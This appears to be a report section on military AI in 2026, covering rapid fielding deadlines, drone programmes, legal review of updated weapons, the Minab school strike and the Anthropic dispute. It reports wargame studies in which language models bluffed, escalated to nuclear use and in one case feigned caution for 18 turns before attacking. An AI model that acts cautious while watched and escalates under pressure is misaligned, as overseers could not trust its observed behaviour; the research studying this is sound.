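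Faults like this are hard to catch before a model goes into use. If one in 1,000 of a model's reports contains a serious fabrication, a test of 500 reports has about a 39 percent chance of revealing the problem. Testers would need about 3,000 reports to raise the chance to 95 percent, and they would have to repeat the test for each new model.

### What the projects had delivered by December 2026

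Swarm Forge attracted 133 submissions, a record for the programme. The department chose 25 companies, including Lockheed Martin and the start-up Anduril, for Crucible 2, a trial planned for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding in Florida (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Each company was to demonstrate its equipment or observe, and then receive a contract to continue.

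US forces had already used the same site in January for what officials called the first armed drone swarm on American soil. In that trial, a drone blew up an inflatable tank, which could not jam the drones or shoot back. These events show that the department can attract companies and run trials quickly, but they don't show whether a swarm package reached an operational unit within 90 days.

GenAI.mil, another of the seven projects, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. It was already open when Hegseth issued the strategy, so its launch provides little evidence about the effect of his deadlines.

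The department also bought more small drones through a related effort, the Drone Dominance Program. Companies compete in four rounds, or "Gauntlets", and the department places orders with the best performers after each one. UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that the armed services had accepted a first batch and that nearly 2,000 more drones were on their way. Harper's (2026) *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* reports that the department planned to buy about 60,000 after the second round. Ukraine uses up to 15,000 drones a day, a rate at which that order would last four days.

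### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's plans for an autonomous warfare organisation grew during the year. In April he told Congress that he would soon announce a sub-unified command, meaning a headquarters inside an existing command, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. On 30 September he instead announced a full combatant command, led by a four-star officer. It would have its own staff, budget and power to buy weapons, and separate careers for officers and enlisted personnel.

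Inside Government Contracts, a law blog, reports that the department's 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the $226 million or so the group had previously received. Together with other drone and counter-drone spending, the request came to nearly $74 billion. Congress can cut such a request, and any organisation would find it difficult to spend such a large and sudden increase well.

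Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the preparations, set out the timetable in a memo on 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives these dates:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's legal powers with Congress |
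| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump the choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The command needs authorisation from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The new organisation is separate from the smaller Autonomous Warfare Command within U.S. Southern Command, the headquarters for operations in Latin America (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

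Hegseth called the preparations Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Vincent notes that France went on to win the war. Though Hegseth probably didn't intend it, the example also shows that a new weapon can win a battle without deciding what happens after the enemy adapts.

*Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth suggested troops would test new weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of the pressure group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Turse that the command was meant to cut out oversight that autonomous weapons badly need. A former Pentagon official expected "a fiasco financially". These are predictions about a command that does not exist yet, but its huge budget, new purchasing powers and fewer checks give them some weight. Ukraine also tests weapons in combat, but it has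 little choice, and its crews depend on the weapons they are testing.

### China's longer plans

Chinese military writers use "intelligentized warfare" to mean war in which AI is central to finding targets, making decisions and controlling weapons. They see it as the next stage after mechanisation and computer networks. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which called for AI to support command decisions, wargaming and military equipment. It also aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

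Later documents treated military use as more urgent. The 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, warned of technological surprise and a growing gap with leading armed forces. President Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" in his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022. The party's recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 plan, adopted in October 2025, repeat that aim and also call for the means to counter such weapons, so China's leaders evidently expect to face them too.

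These documents set directions for years ahead, whereas Hegseth sets deadlines in days. They also don't show how quickly the Chinese army can change weapons it has already fielded. A central government plan may be slow to reach factories, or local officials may already be moving faster than it requires.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). Many of the suppliers were private companies and universities outside the traditional state arms industry. Like Ukraine and the United States, China is trying to use civilian engineers' work for military purposes. The contract notices do not prove that the products worked.

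The Chinese army's own experts have been less confident than the official plans suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the same centre, reviewed 64 articles by Chinese officers and defence specialists, who worried about poor data, weak networks, insufficient testing and systems that commanders could not trust. The articles dated from 2016 to 2022, so some of these problems may have eased. The data problem is difficult to fix in peacetime, because China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979 and has little combat data of its own.

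Simulation is one substitute for combat experience. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" that could take the top role in computer wargames. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a system using the Chinese AI model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. But that speed is useful only if the scenarios resemble a real war, and an army without recent combat experience will have trouble checking whether they do.

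### Lessons that pass between America's adversaries

A military that is not at war can also learn from one that is. Two American officials told Reuters in April 2025 that Chinese officers had been behind Russian lines in Ukraine, with Beijing's approval, to draw tactical lessons. That September, European officials told Reuters that Chinese drone specialists had visited a Russian arms manufacturer to work on military drones. China says it is neutral in the war and has denied supplying weapons to either side.

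North Korea learned more directly, by sending soldiers to fight in Kursk. They faced large numbers of drones there, and survivors could take that experience home. In June 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said Russia had also agreed to help North Korea make Shahed-type drones. Russia would then be passing on an Iranian design, and could share the improvements it had made from using the drones in combat.

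The evidence is stronger for hardware than for tactics or software, because investigators can examine parts from a crashed drone, while an officer's advice leaves no physical evidence. Most of the claims about advice come from American, European or Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to present their adversaries as a united group. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment for 2025 described cooperation among the four countries as growing but mainly bilateral. Russia and China may each prefer not to share their best methods.

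Even limited sharing shortens the time that a new weapon remains unfamiliar to other countries. An American drone that Russia has learned to jam in Ukraine may already be of little use against China. The United States has also learned from its adversaries' weapons. It based its long-range attack drone, LUCAS, on Iran's Shahed and had deployed it to the Middle East by late 2025.

### What general AI models already do

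In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Claude, a general AI model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System targeting software, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

AI also helps choose equipment. An American task force on drone defence, JIATF-401, collected data on commercial products during a month-long exercise called Falcon Peak. In *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026), the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said that AI agents sort the data and compare products from different trials. These agents are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Ross can ask in ordinary English for, say, a radar that costs no more than $15,000 and detects small drones at one to four kilometres, and the system ranks everything the department has tested.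 He expected purchase decisions within "days, not weeks".

The comparison works because the department introduced common test standards earlier in 2026, so every trial since has measured the same things. Without those standards, an AI agent could rank results that were not comparable. Ross said that the answers were only as good as the data. Using an agent to compare trials shortens the time between trial and fielding, and officials can check a doubtful ranking against the original measurements.

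Other uses are still plans. Hegseth's Agent Network project is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Harper's *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (2026) describes a planned tournament in which Marines and other service members will fight an AI opponent in simulations with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. A language model will help them review their decisions afterwards. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) that the Pentagon announced in November that it was developing software to let one person control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles.

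The 30-day rule may give less of a lead than Hegseth hopes, because the models are commercial products that others can use too. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can collect a public model's answers and train their own model to imitate them, without breaking into Pentagon systems. This method is called distillation. An American advantage would then have to come mostly from private combat data and from the forces' skill in using the models, both of which take longer to build than software takes to install.

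### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

As armed forces begin to ask AI models for advice, researchers have tested how they behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

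Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then announced an intended move. It chose its actual move privately, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was accidental.

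| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins do not include games between copies of the same model. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme moves. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game, by the fourth turn.

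Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it was restrained and its opponents took advantage. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it escalated sharply, and opponents that had come to expect restraint did not predict it. In one game, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for caution and then launched a large nuclear attack. Observing an AI system in calm conditions may therefore not reveal how it will behave under pressure.

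Eight of the available moves were concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, and no model used any of them in any game. The most peaceful move any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of moves.

These results are a poor basis for a forecast, for several reasons. GPT-5.2's passive record comes from only four games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Only AI models played, so the results don't show how people would have behaved in the same game. The models were also trying to win a game in which nobody dies, and Payne had written one of the two states' leaders to be risk-tolerant. Developers have since released stronger models that may act differently.

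A second experiment used a much simpler decision and many more trials. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each combination of three situations and four languages, for a total of 3,240 decisions.

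Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the situation or language, but others were very sensitive to wording. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt telling the model to do all its reasoning in English, the figure rose to 93 percent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese, it was 37 percent.

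These percentages show that a small change can have a large effect. When the country was losing badly, two Anthropic models launched in 90 and 97 percent of the English runs, and a third did so in only 10 percent. An office that replaced one of these models with another under a 30-day rule could receive very different advice without anyone deciding to change its policy. The percentages don't measure how often a model would recommend a nuclear attack in a real crisis, because launching was always the winning move and the prompt didn't mention civilians.

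The United States has promised to keep a person involved in nuclear decisions, so the more immediate danger is that advice from AI models influences the people who decide. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them considerably. This agreement may be part of the problem, because a model that usually gives sensible advice is easier to trust when it is badly wrong.

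### Who is reacting to whom

Each government justifies its programme partly by pointing to other countries, a pattern that resembles Jervis's spiral model. According to UAS Vision, Owen West defended the drone purchases by saying that America's adversaries were expanding their drone technology, tactics and industries "at an alarming rate". In its 2019 white paper, China accused the United States of using technological innovation to pursue "absolute military superiority".

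The timing complicates that explanation. China's main documents came out between 2017 and 2025, too early for Hegseth's strategy to have caused them. Hegseth's strategy does not name China or any other rival. He writes that the pace of commercial AI in America's private sector is driving the race. His 30-day deadline follows the release dates of American companies, so it would be the same if China released nothing. Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI* reports that he also complained of a domestic problem, a risk-averse culture that had slowed innovation and kept the best resources from the troops.

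China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. This is above Jennings's threshold for a race in numbers, but China does not publish how much goes to drones or AI. The American jump was only a single year's request. There is good evidence that both countries are preparing to compete in these weapons, but weaker evidence that each new step by one causes a particular step by the other.

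Defenders of speed make a serious argument that it strengthens deterrence. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States could quickly field large numbers of drones and answer any new Chinese weapon, they would have less reason to expect a quick victory over Taiwan. If American forces took years to respond, Chinese leaders might be tempted to act while they held a temporary lead. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched an earlier fast-fielding effort called Replicator in August 2023 to offset China's advantage in numbers. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, draws lessons from Replicator for later reforms.

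CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* applies a similar argument to headquarters. China plans to disrupt American decisions with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles, and a large central staff is slow and easy to target. Smaller staffs with AI agents would be harder to disable and could decide in minutes instead of days. An attacker has less to gain from striking first if the strike can't paralyse the defender.

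That argument is convincing for the time it takes to repair a weakness, but less so for the time it takes to decide on an attack. A faster repair does a rival little harm unless the rival was planning to exploit the weakness. But if both sides decide on attacks in minutes, each has less time to discover that a report about a ship is false, and each may fear that the other will act on a similar mistake.

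Project Grant, the only one of the seven projects that Hegseth presents as a change in deterrence, could add to this fear. He wants to replace "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This seems to mean changing what American forces do and watching how a rival responds. The results might well be informative, but a Chinese commander who noticed a sudden change in American activity would have to decide whether it was a test or the start of an attack.

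## 2023 to 2026: human control when weapons and software keep changing

Frequent redesign can weaken human control in two ways. Each new version may let the machine make one more decision, and each may reach the troops before anyone has tested the previous version, checked that it is lawful or learned how it behaves. The American strategy of January 2026 leaves even less time for this work, because it calls for adopting new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

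### From steering a drone to setting its limits

In 2022 the pilot of an FPV drone looked for a target, decided whether to strike it, steered the drone, and could still call off the attack in the last second. Software has since begun to take over these tasks one at a time.

| Operator's task | What the operator decides | When the operator can still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The target and the moment of impact | Until impact, if the link holds |
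| Confirming a target | Whether to attack something the software has found | Until the link fails |
| Setting an area and time | Where, when and what type of target | Often only before launch |

Machine-vision guidance took over the last part of the steering but left the choice of target to the pilot. When software also searches the video and marks possible targets, the operator's job becomes approving or rejecting them. The operator may then overlook a vehicle the software has not marked, or look less critically at one it has. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe the same effect on commanders when AI filters the information they receive and so shapes the options they consider.

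An operator who sets only an area and a time decides to attack before knowing who will be there. A road that was empty at launch may have an ambulance on it 20 minutes later.

An army that would refuse to give up human control all at once might still give it up over several updates, because jamming provides a good reason for each update and none seems to end human control by itself.

One Ukrainian engineer says his country has already carried out a fully autonomous attack. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Operators then flew other drones to the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His account is the only evidence that a fully autonomous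 attack has killed soldiers. Even if it is accurate, one mission does not show that Ukraine uses such weapons routinely.

Ukraine's rules on human control are unclear. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. The same article also says Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons that use AI. Both statements could be true if the ministry has rules for particular systems but no general policy.

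Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the site that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. An operator who overrules the software gains little if the decision is right and may be blamed if it lets a real attacker through. This pressure is plausible, but it depends on how an army designs the job. An operator with a clear view of the situation, a minute to think and a commander who tolerates missed targets can realistically overrule the software.

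### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but its defence department has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

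Legal reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a particular military target and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. One set of accuracy tests may answer the first question for an artillery shell for decades. But if the weapon is a drone that recognises targets, the answer depends partly on how often it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. Retraining can quickly change that error rate, so the test results that the legal review relies on may soon be out of date.

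The treaty does not specify whether a software update makes a weapon new. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to repeat the review if they modify an approved weapon. If Ukraine applied this to every update, its lawyers would have to review some drones every week. It would be more practical to repeat the review only when an update changes what the weapon can attack, where it can operate or how often it makes mistakes.

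Article 36 is also a weak check because each state reviews its own weapons and most publish little about the results. A front-line workshop that loads new software onto a drone before the next day's mission is unlikely to wait for a legal review.

### Directive 3000.09 and modified weapons

The American directive on autonomous weapons deals with changes more explicitly. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, before fielding and again after a substantial change to its algorithms. After software changes, testers must also run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the update has not broken existing functions, especially safety features.

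The meaning of "substantial" matters because ten small updates could together change a weapon as much as one large one, even if none of them is big enough to require a senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons usually need no senior review, so an army can automate a great deal before the strictest rules apply. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, though not the legal review.

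The directive's current text dates from January 2023. President Trump's deadline for updating it fell in September at the latest, but it is unclear whether the department met it. Tan argued in July for updating the directive's definitions instead of rewriting them completely.

### A retrained model on an unchanged drone

Suppose an army has a drone that recognises military trucks, and the enemy starts hiding its trucks under a new kind of netting. Developers retrain the recognition model on pictures of the netting and load it onto the drone. The airframe, camera, computer chip and warhead stay the same.

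| Earlier test result | Does it still hold? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Range and speed | Yes, if the new model uses about the same power | Nothing |
| Resistance of the radio link to jamming | Yes | Nothing |
| Time needed to process each image | Only if the model is about as large as before | A short test on the drone's own chip |
| Steering onto a chosen target | Partly | Some flights, because the model tells the drone where the target is |
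| Command to abandon an attack | Probably | A quick check, because a failure would be serious |
| Recognition of trucks and other objects | No | The full test, with new images |
| Minimum confidence for an attack | No | The choice of threshold |
| Operators' knowledge of typical mistakes | Partly | A briefing and some practice |

Testers have to repeat the full recognition test, including for objects that the developers did not intend to affect. The model uses many of the same internal numbers to recognise every object, so adjusting them for trucks under netting can make it worse at something else. Invented results show how this could happen:

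| Test images | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 military trucks | 400 | 460 |
| 400 empty scenes | 380 | 388 |
| 100 civilian trucks | 97 | 90 |
| All 1,000 images | 877 (87.7%) | 938 (93.8%) |

The new version is more accurate overall, but it mistakes ten civilian trucks for military ones, up from three with the old version. A summary that gave only the overall accuracy would not show this. Chance could explain part of the difference, so testers would want many more pictures of civilian trucks before approving the update.

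The confidence threshold needs rechecking because a score of 80 percent from the new model may not mean the same thing as it did from the old one. If the new model gives higher scores to everything, the drone will attack more often at the same threshold. Lawyers who approved the weapon based on an error rate of three in 100 should also see the new error rate.

### Three months of approval for a one-month-old model

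Sean Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, compared the 30-day rule with approval times in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026). Courtney found that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely need three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. If a new model came out every month and each authorisation took three months, the services would always have three models waiting, and troops would never receive one less than three months old.

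The services could avoid some of this delay by accepting each other's test results, which they are not required to do. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine faults, its testers would start over.

Other delays protect the quality of the test. A department manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could do well by memorising the answers. Testers need time to collect such data, and they can't keep reusing it once developers have seen it.

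The Barrier Removal Board can help only to a degree because, as Courtney points out, it handles obstacles case by case, after they arise. It also cannot waive a statute such as the 2026 defence authorisation act, which orders the department to set up a team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. Courtney recommends a permanent route to certification with several levels of assurance, and wants operational tests to include deliberate attacks on the software.

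Testers will probably have more changes to check. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. If AI speeds up coding but not testing, the backlog of untested changes will grow. Annett and Giordano warn that competition with other countries can also make military organisations less willing to evaluate new technology thoroughly.

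### An experiment on automation bias

If testing misses a fault, the operator may be the last person who can catch it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how well people catch such faults by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

The participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After a first answer, some received advice from what the researchers described as a human analyst, some from an AI system, and some received none. They could then change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or well tested, and asked participants about their knowledge of AI and experience with it.

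People with the least AI experience were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Participants' reliance on the advice also depended on the task's difficulty, their general trust in AI and how the researchers had described the adviser.

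When a weapon keeps changing, an army may call it "tested" because an earlier version passed its tests, and operators may then trust the new version as much as they would the earlier one. A short course on AI could also leave operators overconfident if it teaches them what the software can do but not where it fails.

The participants were members of the public who were in no danger and had no commander. Trained soldiers might do better because they know aircraft, or worse because they are tired and have only seconds to decide. The experiment also did not test what happens when an adviser changes without the user noticing.

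Chatbots may create a stronger bias than an aircraft-recognition program. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that people increasingly see language models as human, and so expect them to look for the truth and reflect on their advice. Users who expect this are less likely to check the facts themselves.

### Maven before the Iran war

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, now combines video, satellite images, radar and text on one display. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that US forces had introduced Maven's image recognition in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017.

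The investigation describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

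A person decided to attack, so the commander was formally in the loop. But Maven had selected what came to the commander's attention, and human observers had not noticed the vehicle on their own.

Shabibi (2026) also studied American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm, which increased after its introduction. The timing alone does not prove that the software caused the increase, although the headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests it did. The United States had also relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and was attacking more often. Which strikes used Maven is still classified. The study is a good reason to doubt claims that AI made these attacks safer, but it cannot show how many deaths AI caused.

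### The Minab school strike

American forces used Maven on a much larger scale in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Careful review may still be possible at this pace. If 50 teams split 1,000 targets equally over 24 hours, each team would have about 72 minutes per target, and staff may have checked some targets before the war. But careful review takes many trained people, and using software to find targets faster does not increase their number.

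On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Estimates of the deaths range from 150 to 175, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

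The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most explanations come from officials who spoke to journalists. The fullest explanation begins with old intelligence. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that the Americans had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

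American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. On this account, the people who planned the strike may never have seen the analysts' note. Some reports describe the warnings as ignored, which suggests instead that the planners read them and dismissed them.

One explanation blames AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Officials also said that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, 凤凰网 reports. If both accounts are right, these staff and Palantir each expected the other to check the data.

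Erfan says the investigators also blamed staff cuts, including cuts to an office that worked to protect civilians. The newsletter's headline singles out AI, but its summary also lists flawed intelligence, old images and too few people.

Outdated intelligence can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had chosen the wrong building and its databases did not show where the embassy was. An intelligence officer had questioned the target, but the strike went ahead. Minab might have been on the target list in 2026 even without Maven.

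The most convincing explanation is that the old data caused the error and overreliance on Maven helped it go unnoticed. An analyst who compared the target with recent images would probably have noticed the football pitch. There is no sign that a software update caused the strike. It is relevant to rapid iteration because some users misunderstood what the software checked, and frequent changes make such misunderstandings more likely.

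David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military had also said humans make the final calls. This may well be true, but it addresses only who approved the strike. An officer who approves a strike on a school because the database describes it as a military building has little control over the outcome.

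A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) thought the Minab school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Until it does, other armed forces and the software's makers can learn little from the case.

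### Anthropic and the "all lawful uses" demand

A supplier can also try to limit what a military does with its software. The US defence department began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

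Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave him three days to accept the department's terms. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use through Maven.

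Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's bans existed only in its contracts. The company could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the department used Claude. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The department had said that it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. Neither side had announced a plan for such a weapon, so the dispute was mainly about who has the right to rule out a use.

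Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that commanders cannot be certain they will be able to use essential software if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable if the supplier could switch off its product during a battle, but it is less persuasive when applied to Anthropic's two written limits, which the company had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic also had relevant knowledge of some of the ways the model fails, because it had trained and tested it.

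On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

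Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, one judge in the majority had called Claude "unpredictable" and the other had called it "a fundamental black box". If this is a reason to exclude Claude, it also applies to the models that replaced it.

The legal dispute was still open at the start of December. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling was also still in effect when the appeals court decided against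 Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had switched from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He told reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

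This switch may matter more for human control than the rulings do. Maven's users had months to learn where Claude tended to go wrong, then had to start again with models that fail in other ways. Using several suppliers is sensible because one company can fall behind or withdraw, but it also means more versions to test and understand.

### The case for updating quickly

Slow updates can be dangerous too. If crews discover that a drone mistakes ambulances for army trucks, a three-month approval process leaves the faulty software in use. Updates can also add safeguards, such as a map of hospitals that the drone must not attack or a higher confidence threshold near a town. Minab partly supports the argument for speed, since a quick correction to the main database in 2019 might have saved the school.

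The benefit of installing an update quickly depends on the risk that it contains a fault. Suppose a type of drone encounters 1,000 civilian trucks a month and wrongly attacks 30 of them. An update should cut this to 10, but there is a 10 percent chance that it contains a fault that raises the number to 200. If the army installs the update at once, it can expect 29 wrongful attacks in the first month, almost the same as with the old version.

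If crews notice a faulty update within a week and restore the old version, the expected number falls to about 16. A week of testing that reliably catches the fault before release gives almost the same result. Fast updates are therefore much safer when people can spot mistakes quickly and reverse them.

This approach works poorly for drones that attack after losing their link, because nobody sees the last moments of the flight. According to Kokhanovskyy, people had to send other drones to find out what the autonomous ones had hit. If an army can't observe the mistakes these drones make, it has to find them before it releases the update.

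A country under attack may still accept less testing than a country at peace. People can die if an update to Ukraine's interceptor drones comes late. Hoskins, who is sceptical about human control, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

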